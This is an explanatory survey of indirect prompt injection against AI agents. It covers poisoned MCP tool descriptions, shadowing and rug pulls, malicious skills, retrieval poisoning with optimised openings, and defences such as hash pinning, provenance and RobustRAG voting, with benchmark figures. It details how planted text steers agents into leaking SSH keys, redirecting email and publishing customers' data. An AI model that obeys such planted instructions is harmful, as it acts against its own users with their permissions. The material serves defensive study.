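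In another experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server with an email tool and a malicious server with an addition tool. The addition tool's description contained a false rule about how to send email. When the user asked Cursor to send a message, Cursor sent it to the attacker's address instead of the recipient the user had named. The company calls this shadowing. The agent did not have to call the malicious tool, so someone reading the log would see only a call to the trusted tool, with the wrong address among its arguments.

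These demonstrations did not include success rates. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measured the attack with 1,348 test cases based on 45 real MCP servers and their 353 tools. Each case added a poisoned tool description to the system prompt beside the server's genuine tools, then gave the agent an innocent request. An attack counted as a success only if the agent called a genuine tool to carry out the malicious action. The average success rate across 20 model settings was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Every model recognised and refused the attack in less than 3% of cases. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

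*When the Manual Lies* (2026) reports much higher rates on a smaller benchmark of 32 cases, each run five times per model. When the attacker wanted to run commands, attacks succeeded 98% of the time against GPT-4o and 96% against Claude 4 Sonnet, but only 15% against Qwen3 32B. The models completed the user's own task in at least 97% of these runs, so a user who checked only the result would have had no reason for suspicion. Rates vary so much between benchmarks and models that no single figure can represent tool poisoning in general.

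In MCPTox, Wang, Gao and colleagues took attack texts written for tool results and put them in tool descriptions, where almost none of them worked. This complicates the idea that descriptions are the strongest position. The texts contained only a command. An agent can act at once on a command it reads in the middle of a task, but it reads descriptions before it has a task. A description therefore has to state when its instruction applies, and a plausible reason for the instruction also helps.

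The author of a description also has to guess what users will ask for, and has limited space. Dai and colleagues note that OpenAI rejects tool descriptions longer than 1,024 characters. When they imposed a length limit on one existing attack, its success rate fell from 81.2% to 31%. Their own method could still change an agent's arguments with short, natural-sounding descriptions. None of these experiments compares equally well-adapted attacks in a description and in a tool result. The argument that descriptions are the strongest position therefore depends on when the agent reads them and how many requests they can affect.

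### Winning the choice between tools

Some authors want the agent to choose their tool over a rival's. If an agent has access to thousands of tools, their descriptions won't all fit in the context, so the software first has to narrow them down. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, set out the two steps. A retriever turns the user's request *q* and each tool's document *d* into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. It keeps the *k* documents most similar to the request:

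D_k = the k documents d in D with the highest Sim(f_q(q), f_d(d))

Here D is the whole tool library, f_q and f_d compute the embeddings, and Sim measures how similar they are. The model then reads *q* and D_k and chooses one tool.

The attack, ToolHijacker, uses a description with two parts, R ⊕ S. The attacker writes R to resemble likely requests, so that the retriever finds the document, and S to make the model choose it. Shi and colleagues assumed that the attacker could not see the tool library, the retriever, the model or the value of *k*, and could not send test requests to the system, so the attacker practises on a substitute. For each task, the researchers wrote five sample requests and had a language model write R as a description of a tool that would answer them. They then had it propose versions of S, tested these on their own copy of Llama-3.3-70B against invented rival tools,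 and kept the versions that got the tool chosen most often.

With GPT-4o as the target, the agent chose the planted tool for 96.43% of requests in a library with 199 genuine tools, and for 85.14% in one with 9,650. Each figure covers seven tasks with 100 differently worded requests. The researchers also tested the two parts separately on one task. With R alone, the retriever always found the document, but the model chose it only 5% of the time. The model chose it 63% of the time with S alone and 99% with both. PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack designed for retrieval systems, reached 37.29% in the small library and 80% in the large one, so ToolHijacker's advantage was much smaller in the larger, more realistic library.

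The target models are now old, and the experiments start with the malicious document already in the library. However, a high success rate is harder to reach here than in some other attacks. *ToolTweak* (2025) points out that a jailbreak succeeds as soon as it gets past the defences, while an attack on tool selection has to influence the agent consistently across many requests. It is also hard to say exactly where an attack begins, because honest authors want agents to choose their tools too, and persuasive wording in a description doesn't prove that the tool is malicious.

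### Changes after approval

A user who approves a tool has checked, at most, its description on that day. The server can later send a different description, which Invariant Labs calls a rug pull. Willison gives the example of a tool that looks safe on day one and by day seven is sending the user's access keys to an attacker. An attacker can combine a rug pull with shadowing, so that a server the user approved long ago redirects a trusted tool, even if none of the server's own tools ever run.

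Skills have the same weakness. Li and colleagues, who analysed the specification along with incident reports and earlier research, explain that a user approves a skill with its declared actions in mind, but the skill can direct the agent to do anything the agent is able to do unless the software imposes its own limits. The approval also isn't tied to a particular version of the skill's text, so it still applies after the text changes.

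An attacker may not even need to change the skill. Li and colleagues describe a June 2026 demonstration by the company Air Security. Its researchers submitted a skill to a community repository. The maintainers reviewed and accepted it, and the researchers advertised it on Instagram. The skill's files were clean and no scanner applied to it found a problem, but its instructions sent the agent to a documentation page that the researchers controlled. They put the attack on that page after the skill had passed review, and gained control of more than 26,000 agents.

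Here the researchers had written both the skill and the page. Even if a skill's author is honest, relying on someone else's page gives that page's owner a similar opportunity. Air Security scanned 142,836 published skills and found that 17,822 (about 12%) referred to outside sources of instructions that it considered untrusted.

### What the survey of 42,447 skills found

*Agent Skills in the Wild*, a survey by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of the 31,132 skills it analysed. The most common categories were data exfiltration, at 13.3%, and privilege escalation (gaining more access than the skill's purpose requires), at 11.8%. The researchers had collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025, then removed duplicates, very short skills and others they could not use. Li and colleagues cite the survey, but it does not support their statements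 that the 26.1% refers to all 42,447 skills and that prompt injection was the most common kind of vulnerability.

The survey counts careless skills as vulnerable, as well as malicious ones. A script that installs the newest version of another program without checking what it contains is vulnerable even if its author meant no harm. In a sample of 200 skills that people had checked by hand, Liu and colleagues' scanner found 82.5% of the vulnerable ones, and 86.7% of those it flagged were vulnerable. Half of the false alarms were legitimate security tools, which need access that would look suspicious elsewhere. Allowing for such errors, the researchers put the true share of vulnerable skills between 23% and 30%, which is high for a marketplace two months after the format appeared. They found patterns that they consider strong signs of malicious intent in 5.2% of the skills.

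### When the skill contains the malware

In December 2025, researchers at Cato Networks built a skill presented as an image-to-GIF converter. When the agent ran the skill's script, it downloaded and started MedusaLocker, a program that encrypts a victim's files for ransom. A script's code does not enter the context, so the agent received only normal output. The attack did not need a planted instruction to persuade the model to do anything unusual, because the user wanted it to run the converter.

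Putting harmful code in a tool is a software supply-chain attack, because the victim installs the code along with the product. *MalTool* (2026) distinguishes this from prompt injection. Earlier researchers mostly studied how a malicious tool's name and description get people to install it and agents to select it, and paid little attention to the harmful code inside.

The author of a tool or skill description can write part of the system prompt, which a content writer by definition cannot. This gives the author more power, but they still depend on the model to carry out the attack. An author who ships code no longer depends on the model once the script runs. Either author has to get someone to install the product, while the sender of a malicious email does not. This makes placing the text, one of the four steps of an attack, harder, but once the product is installed, the agent is almost certain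 to read the description.

But the presence of a script is not a reliable dividing line, because instructions alone can tell an agent to download and run a program. Liu and colleagues found that 88.5% of the skills they analysed contained only instructions. Once the agent has followed such an instruction, the program can carry out the rest of the attack without the model's cooperation.

Criminals have used skills in both ways. In the ClawHavoc campaign of early 2026, twelve accounts published at least 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub, the main marketplace for an agent called OpenClaw. The skills stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. ClawHub accepted skills from any account more than a week old. Another malicious skill, on the marketplace skills.sh, had more than 1.7 million recorded installations in July 2026. The number of victims may be much smaller, since Li and colleagues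 list inflated download counts among that campaign's techniques.

### Review, signing, pinning and registries

Somebody has to install a tool or skill, so it can be checked first. OpenAI reviewed every ChatGPT plugin before publication in 2023 and 2024. MCP has no such requirement, and neither do the major skill marketplaces. A review can catch crude attacks, but the reviewer has to judge whether a page of ordinary language fits a one-sentence description of its purpose. Software that looks for unnatural wording doesn't help much. One such filter missed 85.71% of the malicious descriptions that Shi and colleagues had a language model write.

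Sometimes a reviewer has nothing malicious to find. The security company SafeDep demonstrated this with a script that relied on another package without specifying a version. An attacker could publish a malicious version of that package after the review, and the script would install it the next time it ran.

A publisher can sign the files cryptographically, and the user's software then checks that nobody has altered them since. If the marketplace also verifies who its publishers are, an attacker can no longer pass off a skill as the work of a well-known company. The signature does not show that the publisher is honest, and an attacker who has taken over the publisher's account and signing key can sign a malicious update.

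Pinning directly addresses rug pulls. Invariant Labs recommends storing a hash of the tool's description, a short fingerprint computed from the text, and checking it before using the tool. If the description has changed, the software can block the tool or ask the user to approve it again. But a pinned description may have been malicious from the start. The hash also covers only the description, so it would not have changed in Air Security's demonstration, and it can't detect when a search company starts sending different answers.

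Frequent updates make pinning tiresome, because the user has to approve each one. Li and colleagues suggest asking for approval only when a change is large enough to affect the skill's behaviour. Whether a change is that large would be hard to measure, since they also cite experiments in which three lines of text were enough to redirect an agent.

A curated registry can combine these measures by scanning and signing each skill before offering it for download. At least one already does, but agents can still install skills from elsewhere. Registries also can't remove copies stored elsewhere. The platforms that hosted the July 2026 skill removed it within twelve hours of being told, but copies remained in other repositories, on sites that had mirrored the listing and on users' computers. An installed skill is a folder of files, and the specification provides no way to withdraw it.

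## How does planted text get retrieved, and can retrieval limit it?

An agent receives the description of every tool its user has installed, but usually only the few passages a search returns from a large mailbox or shared folder. Planted text has no effect unless the search returns it. The EchoLeak attack got around this limit by covering many workplace topics in one long email. An attacker who wants a more reliable method needs to know how the search ranks passages and what people are likely to ask.

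### How a search ranks passages

Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe the usual procedure. The software cuts each document into passages, and an embedding model computes an embedding, or vector, for each one, as with tool descriptions. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. When a user asks a question, the software turns the question into a vector too and measures how close it is to each passage. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

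sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the question's vector and d is the passage's. We get q · d by multiplying the first number in q by the first number in d, doing the same for the rest, and adding up the results. Dividing by the lengths of the vectors, ‖q‖ and ‖d‖, leaves only their direction, so the score lies between −1 and 1. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but if they had just two, a question at (3, 4) and a passage at (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96, while a passage at (4, −3) would score 0.

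The software sorts the passages by score and passes only the top K to the model. Suppose K is five and an employee asks how to claim back travel costs. An attacker has sent the company an email, which we consider in two versions. The first contains only an instruction to the model, and the second adds an opening about travel claims. The scores in this example are invented.

| Passage | Score | Rank with the first email | Rank with the second email |
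|---|---|---|---|
| Travel expenses policy | 0.83 | 1 | 1 |
| How to fill in the claim form | 0.80 | 2 | 2 |
| Questions about receipts | 0.77 | 3 | 3 |
| Rules for booking hotels | 0.72 | 4 | 5 |
| Mileage rates | 0.69 | 5 | 6 |
| Guide to the company credit card | 0.64 | 6 | 7 |
| Planted email, instruction only | 0.11 | 7 | – |
| Planted email with the new opening | 0.74 | – | 4 |

The first email misses the top five. The second comes fourth and pushes out the page on mileage rates, so the attacker has also removed some legitimate information from the results. The second email only had to score higher than the fifth-best legitimate passage. If the company had five pages that scored above 0.75, that email would have missed the top five as well.

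### One planted item in eleven collections

Many earlier experiments on indirect prompt injection skipped the retrieval step, for example by having the user ask about the email that held the hostile text. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) measured how often a single planted item is retrieved. (This is not the Chang of the nine-dimension taxonomy.) They used 11 collections from BEIR, a standard benchmark for search systems, covering subjects such as medicine and finance. The largest, MS MARCO, has 8.8 million documents. For each collection, they took 100 of the benchmark's questions, made one hostile item per question, and checked whether it reached the top five results. Each item contained an instruction to answer "yes" whatever the user had asked.

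When the hostile instruction stood alone, the search never returned it in any of the collections. The researchers then put a few carefully chosen tokens in front of it.

| Length of the added opening | Average share of questions for which the item reached the top five | Lowest collection | Highest collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 tokens | 28.4% | 0.4% | 94.0% |
| 5 tokens | 63.0% | 7.6% | 100% |
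| 10 tokens | 94.1% | 74.0% | 100% |

With a ten-token opening, the item reached the top five for every question in five of the collections and for at least 97% of questions in three more. The rates in the other three were 87.6% (a collection on COVID-19), 77.5% (a collection of arguments) and 74.0% (MS MARCO). Openings of around 15 tokens typically raised the last two rates above 80%.

The method separates the two jobs that planted text has to do. One part, x, makes the search return the item, and the other part, a, carries the instruction. ToolHijacker divided a tool's description in the same way. With E for the embedding model and s_K for the score of the K-th best honest passage, the attacker needs

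sim(E(q), E(x ⊕ a)) > s_K

The attacker can't see the collection and so doesn't know s_K. Chang and colleagues therefore searched for the opening with the highest score. Their program draws random tokens for each position, uses the embedding model to measure how close each candidate is to the question, and makes the tokens in the best candidates more likely in the next round. After several rounds, most draws score well. This is an old optimisation technique called the cross-entropy method, and it doesn't require knowing how the embedding model works internally. It treats each position separately, which is a reasonable shortcut because many embedding models are not very sensitive to word order.

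With an embedding model from OpenAI or Voyage AI, the search cost about $0.21 per question, and with the most expensive service tested it cost up to $0.76. At $0.21 each, an attacker would pay about $21 to cover 100 different questions with separate items. The attacker can also reuse an opening. When attached to hostile texts it was not designed for, an opening still raised those texts' similarity to the question, in some cases from about −0.1 to 0.76.

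They compared eight embedding models, from small open ones to commercial services, but only on the finance collection. They describe the results as near-perfect for all eight, although OpenAI's model had a rate of 80% in a later test on the same collection. Larger and newer models were not clearly safer.

### What the attacker has to guess

The attack's success depended on how much legitimate material closely matched the question, while the size of the collection had no visible effect. In MS MARCO, the fifth-best legitimate passage had an average match score of 0.75 when the attack succeeded and 0.82 when it failed. In NFCorpus, a medical collection where the attack never failed, the average was about 0.64. A company is therefore easier to attack on subjects it has written little about. A rare question about an obscure product may have only one relevant page, which leaves four of the top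 five places for passages that barely match.

The attacker also has to know what the user will ask. The researchers knew the exact question in these experiments, which makes retrieval much easier. Copying the question into the planted text can then be enough. Chang and colleagues describe this older trick as largely ineffective, and it did worse than their openings with the same number of tokens. It reached only about 20% on the collection of arguments. But in a later experiment with false facts, copying the whole question got one planted text into the top five for 97% to 100% of questions. It also succeeded every time in four of the five tasks they gave to agents running on GPT-4o.

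In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same with another embedding model. They planted five documents per question, each containing the question and a hostile instruction. At least one planted document reached the top ten for every question about scientific claims and for 98.8% of the medical questions. Optimised openings are shorter than a copied question and help when the instruction is far from the topic, but an attacker who knows the question may not need them.

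Real attackers plant their text before anyone asks a question, so they usually have to guess what the question will be. Getting the wording slightly wrong is not a serious problem. When a program reworded the questions, the openings that Chang and colleagues had made still worked at least 90% of the time in most collections, but only about 44% of the time in the COVID-19 collection. Designing the opening for several wordings at once restored most of the lost success rate.

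Sung and colleagues tested how much of a question an attacker needs to know. They took 162 long scientific claims, each with at least eight useful words, and gave the attacker two of those words at random, about a fifth of the total. The attacker again planted five documents per claim. At least one of them reached the top ten results for 39.5% of the claims, and for 89.5% when the attacker had four words. Medical queries in the same study averaged only two or three useful words, so two words often revealed the entire query.

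*InceptionRAG* (2026) proposes planted documents for an attacker who does not know exactly how a user will word a question. Each document has a likely question as its subject line and related keywords at the end, much like an ordinary memo with tags. The EchoLeak researchers prepared in a similar way for subjects that employees often ask about, but a question about a confidential project is much harder to anticipate.

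The success of an optimised opening also depends on the embedding model. One that Chang and colleagues designed on a small Qwen model succeeded only 10% of the time against OpenAI's. Openings designed on OpenAI's model transferred better, succeeding 74% of the time on average across the models tested. An attacker who cannot find out which model a company uses may prefer to write naturally about the expected topic.

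All these experiments used simple retrieval. Mu and colleagues report that hybrid search, which combines embeddings with word matching, is now the mainstream approach. Many systems also pass a longer list of results to a reranker, a second model that compares each passage with the question more closely. Chang and colleagues did not test their attack against hybrid search or a reranker. Sung and colleagues did test a hybrid, and one planted document containing the question reached the top ten for 100% of the scientific claims and 88.9% of the medical queries. However, their hybrid used an older way of representing meaning, and word matching favours a copy of the question. An optimised opening made of a jumble of related tokens might do worse, so these results do not show how well such openings would work against current systems.

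### From the search result to the stolen key

Getting into the top five is the second of the four steps of an attack. To test the rest, Chang and colleagues used emails from the energy company Enron. They chose an employee with a long email history and had a language model write ten questions that this person might often ask, such as how the company confirmed deals with brokers. They planted one email for each question. The user then asked an agent to search the mailbox and answer the question or summarise what it found.

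In a system of several cooperating GPT-4o agents, a planted email led an agent to run the attacker's program and give away the user's SSH key in 80% of trials. The email combined an optimised opening with a copy of the question. The attack succeeded in 72% of trials with the opening alone and 56% with the copied question alone. The search returned the email every time in all three versions, so the difference must have come from what the agents did after reading it, or from chance, since there were only ten questions with five runs each.

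When a single GPT-4o agent handled the whole task, the attack succeeded in only 2% to 4% of trials. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent running the program in the larger system never read the email it came from, and trusted the program because another agent had sent it. The 80% success rate therefore describes one arrangement of agents and shouldn't be applied to email assistants in general. The single agent complied more often with a less alarming request, sending a phishing link to all the user's contacts in at least 92% of trials.

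OpenAI has since superseded GPT-4o, and a newer model, GPT-5.6-Luna, resisted all 40 of the original office attacks in the taxonomy study, so the figures for stolen keys could be much lower today. The retrieval results may hold up better, because the attack on the search doesn't depend on which language model reads the results. The researchers also knew each question in advance. The agents rewrote some questions before searching, which cut the success rate of a copied question to 56% in one task, but the optimised opening still succeeded every time.

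### Channels without this barrier

Some assistants read a stranger's text without first ranking it against other text for relevance. If a user asks for a summary of the newest email, the assistant reads whichever message arrived last, whatever it is about, so an attacker only needs to have sent that message. The same applies to a page that the user has open, an invitation when the user asks about the week's events, or a ticket at the front of the support queue. People do ask assistants about their latest email, and for that request, a test that starts with the hostile message in the context is realistic. Chang and colleagues call experiments with the latest email idealised, and such experiments are a poor guide to search over a full mailbox.

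On the web, an attacker first has to get a search engine to rank the page highly. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, expect attackers to use ordinary search engine optimisation, but think it unlikely that one attacker could control all the top results. This assumption is plausible, but they don't measure it. They also point out that one bad page can be enough. Google's AI Overview, which writes a summary above the search results, once suggested putting glue on pizza because it had relied on unreliable web pages.

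An agent may search many times during one task. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, contrast this with older systems, which search once using the user's own words. The agent writes a query, then uses the results to write the next one. This makes the exact wording of the queries harder for an attacker to predict, but gives planted text more chances to appear. These chances are not independent, because the agent stays on roughly the same subject. Planted text that appears early can also suggest what to search for next and lead the agent to more of the attacker's pages. If the agent saves notes and later searches them, any planted text in the notes can be retrieved again.

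### Planting false facts

Planted text can do harm without giving the model any instructions. Researchers have studied this mainly as corpus poisoning, the planting of false or disruptive documents in a searchable collection. In 2023, according to *RevPRAG* (2024), a team changed words in planted passages to bring them closer to a set of sample questions. *PoisonedRAG* (2024), by Zou, Geng, Wang and Jia, added the goal of making a model give a specific false answer to a specific question, both chosen by the attacker. With five texts planted per question in a collection of millions, the attack succeeded up to 90% of the time.

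Mu and colleagues say such a text has to meet two conditions. The search must return it for the chosen question, and it must then mislead the model. When the attacker can't see inside the retrieval system, Zou and colleagues meet the first condition by starting the text with the question itself. The rest of the text supports the false answer, for instance that Mount Fuji is the world's highest mountain. The text contains no commands, so a filter that looks for them would not flag it.

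Later attacks needed less planted text. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, which plants only one text per question, and reported better results than earlier attacks. Chang and colleagues tried the original PoisonedRAG method with one text and an older open model, Llama-2-7B. On a collection of ordinary factual questions, the search returned the false text 99% of the time, but the model gave the false answer to only 58% of the questions. Their own method matched this with an opening of two tokens.

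They also planted false passages with no opening. The search returned these for 46% of questions in one collection, 56% in another and 100% in a third. It never returned the earlier unoptimised text because that text was an instruction unrelated to the questions. A false passage on the right subject already resembles the question because it claims to answer it, so an attacker who only wants to mislead people can get one retrieved without any special technique.

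The planted texts also displace honest ones. In one of Sung and colleagues' tests with the hybrid search, 66.3% of the scientific claims had at least one relevant document in the top ten before the attack. After they planted five documents for each claim, the share fell to 54.7%. The user may then get a poor answer even if the model ignores everything the attacker wrote.

### Controlling who can write

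The surest way to keep planted text out of the search results is to keep it out of the collection. The online shop described earlier could let its support agent search only policies written by staff. Customers then couldn't get text to the agent through that search, however well they predicted the question.

The shop would lose old tickets, though, which often contain the best description of a fault and its fix, and customers' opinions of products, which other shoppers want to know. This approach makes little sense for a mailbox, which people keep in order to hear from others. A company could also use two collections, with staff documents for questions about policy and customers' text for questions about customers' experiences. This limits the attacker to the second kind of question.

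A less drastic measure is to record where each passage came from and who could have written it. The search could then prefer staff documents, or allow no more than one outside passage in the top five. The record has to distinguish a site owner's text from customers' reviews, which most of the chatbot plugins Kaya and colleagues examined failed to do.

*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) uses provenance later, when the software assembles the context and ranks retrieved text below the operator's instructions. It adds a filter on the user's input and a check on the output. The three measures together reduced the attack success rate across three models from 71.4% to 11.3%, but this result mixes direct with indirect injection and doesn't show how much provenance contributed. The work on role confusion suggests that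 a model may also follow retrieved text despite its label. A limit enforced by the search software is more dependable, because a passage that never enters the context cannot influence the model. Developers can also train models to ignore planted instructions, but this doesn't restore legitimate passages that the attacker has pushed out of the search results.

### Filtering the results

The optimised openings look strange, so a filter for unnatural text might catch them. Such a filter could use perplexity, which is higher when a language model predicts a text less well. In the finance collection, Chang and colleagues measured an average perplexity of 46.6 for legitimate documents and 154.1 for planted ones. They then repeated the hostile text once within the same document. Because repetition is easy to predict, the average for planted documents fell to 14.4, well below the 46.6 for legitimate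 ones. A filter could also reject repetitive text, but planted text that reads naturally and covers the expected topic would pass both tests.

Deleting random words from each document had almost no effect on the attack. Deleting only the words the attacker had added weakened it, but a defender doesn't know which words those are. Many were common words that also appear in legitimate documents on the same subject. In the finance collection, the most frequent added word was "business".

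Sung and colleagues tested a filter against planted documents that copy the question. It rejects any document that contains too many of the question's words, with the limit set at 95% and rare words counting for more. They measured the quality of the honest search results with a standard score from 0 to 1, which is higher when relevant documents appear near the top. The filter removed every planted document that contained the whole question. Search quality fell only from 0.465 to 0.440 for scientific claims, but it fell by about half for medical queries, from 0.267 to 0.134, because an honest document usually contains both words of a two-word query.

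An attacker can get round the filter by using only some of the question's words. With four words from each question, planted documents still reached the top ten for 78.0% of the scientific claims and 22.3% of the medical queries. A much stricter limit of 40% reduced these shares to 5.3% and 0.3%, but the quality of honest results fell sharply, to 0.082 and 0.065. Search is supposed to favour text that looks like a good answer to the question, so a filter of this kind has little basis for telling planted documents from honest ones. Sung and colleagues also tried reordering the results to make them more varied, but this did not keep out any more planted documents.

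### Answering from each passage separately

Xiang and colleagues propose RobustRAG, a defence designed on the assumption that some planted text will be retrieved. Normally, the model reads all the retrieved passages together, so an instruction in one can make it disregard the others. With RobustRAG, the model answers the question separately for each passage, or each small group of passages, and the software then combines the answers. An instruction in one passage can corrupt the answer based on that passage or group, but not the others.

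The simplest way to combine the answers from retrieved passages is a vote. Suppose a customer asks how many days they have to return a product, and the search returns five passages, one of which an attacker planted to support the answer "60 days". The correct answer is 30 days, but an old page may also say 60. The attacker does best by adding one vote to the wrong answer that already has the most votes.

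| Votes from the four honest passages | Lead for 30 days | Result with the planted vote | Is the correct answer guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days: 4 | 4 | 4 to 1 | Yes |
| 30 days: 3; 60 days: 1 | 2 | 3 to 2 | Yes |
| 30 days: 2; 60 days: 1; no answer: 1 | 1 | 2 to 2 | No |
| 30 days: 2; 60 days: 2 | 0 | 2 to 3 | No |

In general, if n₁ honest passages support the leading answer, n₂ support the runner-up, and the attacker controls k′ passages, the leading answer is safe when

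n₁ − n₂ > k′

This guarantee holds whatever the attacker writes, even if the attacker knows how the defence works. A filter offers no such guarantee, because a new attack may get past it. But the rule protects the leading answer even when that answer is wrong, so if three honest pages are out of date, the vote will give the outdated answer.

Xiang and colleagues count keywords because people seldom phrase an answer the same way, and a simple count would treat "Everest" and "Mount Everest" as different answers. Each separate answer can add at most one to a keyword's count, and the model writes the final answer from the most frequent keywords without rereading the passages. For longer texts, they combine the model's predictions one token at a time. For each passage, the model assigns every possible next token a probability between 0 and 1, which limits how far a planted passage can shift the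 total.

The tests of RobustRAG used GPT-3.5 and two open models of the same period, usually with one planted passage among ten. On questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary retrieval. For 38% of the questions, the answer was proven to stay correct whatever the planted passage contained. The other correct answers had no such proof, although many might still survive a real attack. In tests with PoisonedRAG and planted instructions, the attack success rate fell from over 90% to about 10%.

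The guarantee assumes that the attacker controls few of the passages. Sung and colleagues' five planted documents took an average of five places in the top ten for scientific claims. Even if the five remaining honest passages all agreed, they would lead by at most five votes, and the guarantee would fail because the rule requires a lead of more than five. Provenance could help by giving each writer one vote instead of each passage, but on the open web one attacker can own several sites. Sung and colleagues also mention ReliabilityRAG, a 2025 defence that considers how reliable each document seems and provides stronger guarantees. But it is hard to find a sign of reliability that an attacker can't fake, which is why Xiang and colleagues decided not to rely on search rank or dates.

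A vote also needs several passages that can each answer the question independently. If only one page covers the subject, or if the answer combines facts from different pages, the separate answers may all be useless. Putting several passages in each group helps when facts must be combined, but it leaves fewer groups to vote and lets one planted passage corrupt a whole group. Many of an agent's tasks offer nothing to vote on. When a user asks for a reply to a particular email, that email is the only source, and the agent has to read what its sender wrote.

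## Is writing content weaker than controlling the prompt?

An attacker who can type into an agent's chat box usually has more influence over the model than one who can only plant content. The model reads the chat message because it has to answer it, without a search having to retrieve it first. But the damage also depends on whose permissions the agent is using, and a planted email can lead the agent to act with the victim's permissions.

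An attacker can control the prompt in two ways. A malicious user has an account and types whatever they like. Another attacker can sometimes change what an honest user sends, as with the website described earlier that adds text to whatever its visitors copy. The second position is the strongest of all, because the model is certain to read the attacker's text and the agent acts with the victim's permissions, but outsiders rarely have it. The table compares the content writer with the malicious user.

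| | Malicious user | Content writer |
|---|---|---|
| Will the model read the text? | Yes | Only if the agent finds or opens it |
| Knowledge of the task | Chooses the task | Has to guess it |
| Knowledge of the system prompt | Can ask for it and test its limits | Usually a guess, though many operators use standard wording |
| Feedback | Sees every answer | Rarely sees the victim's agent, but can practise on a public product |
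| Several turns | Can answer a refusal and try again | Cannot reply, but can plant instructions for later turns |
| Rank of the text | A user's message | The lowest rank if the software labels it properly, sometimes a higher one |
| Permissions | Their own, plus whatever the operator lends the agent | The victim's |
| Number of victims | Usually the operator alone | Everyone whose agent reads the text |
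| Traceability | An account and a record of the conversation | The agent's actions appear under the victim's name |

### Whose permissions the attacker uses

Anyone who sent the EchoLeak email could have reached a company's mail and files through an employee's Copilot. With their own Copilot subscription, the same person could try any prompt but would find only documents they could already open. For stealing other people's data, an email that works occasionally is therefore more useful than full control of the prompt in one's own account.

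The difference is smaller in customer service, where the operator gives the agent some of its own authority and a malicious user can misuse it too. At the online shop described earlier, a false refund costs the company the same whether the customer asks for it in a chat or in a ticket. Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, wrote 100 messages, covering ten kinds of service, in which customers try to talk a company's agent into refunds and other favours against its policy. Across the five models tested, the attacks worked best against airline support. The most reliable trick was to split a request into parts that looked harmless and have the agent combine them. Zhang scored only the model's first reply and gave it no tools, so the tests don't show how often a customer would get the money, or what a longer conversation could achieve.

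A planted review can reach every shopper whose agent reads it, while a malicious user's chat normally affects only that conversation. Kaya and colleagues point out that a website's chatbot that has stored a hostile comment can retrieve it again for later visitors.

The victims may also have trouble finding out who was responsible. If an agent buys the wrong product because of a review, the shop's records show an ordinary order from the customer's account. In 13 of the 15 chatbot plugins that collected text from the site, the owner's dashboard did not show which passages the chatbot had retrieved. The review may still be on the page with an account name, which gives an investigator a lead, but the owner of a hostile web page can change it after the attack. Direct attackers do not always leave a good record either. Eight of the 17 plugins let visitors forge parts of the conversation, and none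 of their dashboards showed the forgeries.

### Both kinds of attack in one online shop

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured direct and indirect attacks on web-browsing agents in *Who Pays the Price?*. Their benchmark, StakeBench, which is separate from the earlier experiments with a proactive shopping assistant, runs in a simulated shop where an agent can search for products, read and write reviews, and place orders. An indirect attacker could use reviews, ratings and sellers' product information, but could not change the page's structure, the system prompt or the user's message. In one attack, the attacker planted a review disguised as a delivery alert, with instructions for the agent to post the customer's address as a public comment.

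The researchers wrote 22 attack templates, nine direct and 13 indirect, and applied each to 12 product categories, which gave 264 cases. They tested two agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, each with GPT-5 and with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They ran each case three times on each of the four combinations of agent and model, for a total of 3,168 runs.

Direct attacks succeeded in 76.85% to 92.28% of runs, depending on the combination, and indirect attacks in 41.67% to 68.59%. In the direct attacks, the researchers added to or replaced an honest user's instruction, so the user was the victim. The direct rates therefore measure the second, rarer kind of prompt control, not attacks by a malicious customer.

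The published results are also not a controlled comparison, because the two sets of templates have different wording and partly different goals. For example, the direct attack on an order changed its quantity, while the indirect ones sent the goods to another address. One indirect template, designed to trap the agent in an endless loop between product pages, had no direct counterpart. The indirect attacks also had to compete with an honest request, which a direct attack could replace. Sorting the results by goal and averaging them over the four combinations removes some of the mismatch.

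| What the attacker wanted | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| A biased assessment of a product | 92% | 92% |
| The purchase of a product the attacker chose | 81% | 77% |
| A cancelled purchase | 99% | 79% |
| A changed order | 86% | 56% |
| Several orders instead of one | 62% | 29% |
| A low rating or hostile review | 96% | 41% |
| Public disclosure of order details or personal data | 77% | 17% |

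In the first two rows, the two routes succeed almost equally often. The user had asked for advice or a purchase, so the planted review influenced a decision the agent had to make anyway. The gap is widest for disclosing private data, which has nothing to do with shopping. When a review told it to publish private data, GPT-5 almost never did so in one of the two agents and never did in the other, while Gemini did so in 11% to 53% of runs. Direct attacks did not always do better. With Gemini in NanoBrowser, a review claiming that the shop was losing single orders got the agent to place three separate orders in 75% of runs, compared with 42% for the direct attack with a similar goal.

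Wang and colleagues also varied a single attack to test how much it mattered that the attacker's goal was close to the user's task. When the planted review tried to make the agent buy a different product in the category the user had asked for, the attack succeeded in 70.83% of runs with BrowserUse and 79.17% with NanoBrowser. With a product from another category, the rates fell to 30.56% and 27.78%. When the attacker wanted something other than a purchase, they were 5.56% and 27.78%.

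An attacker whose content stays on topic is also harder to notice. Attacks aimed at the user succeeded in about half of the runs, but the user's task went wrong in fewer than one in five. For example, a customer who checks only that a parcel is on its way will see nothing wrong.

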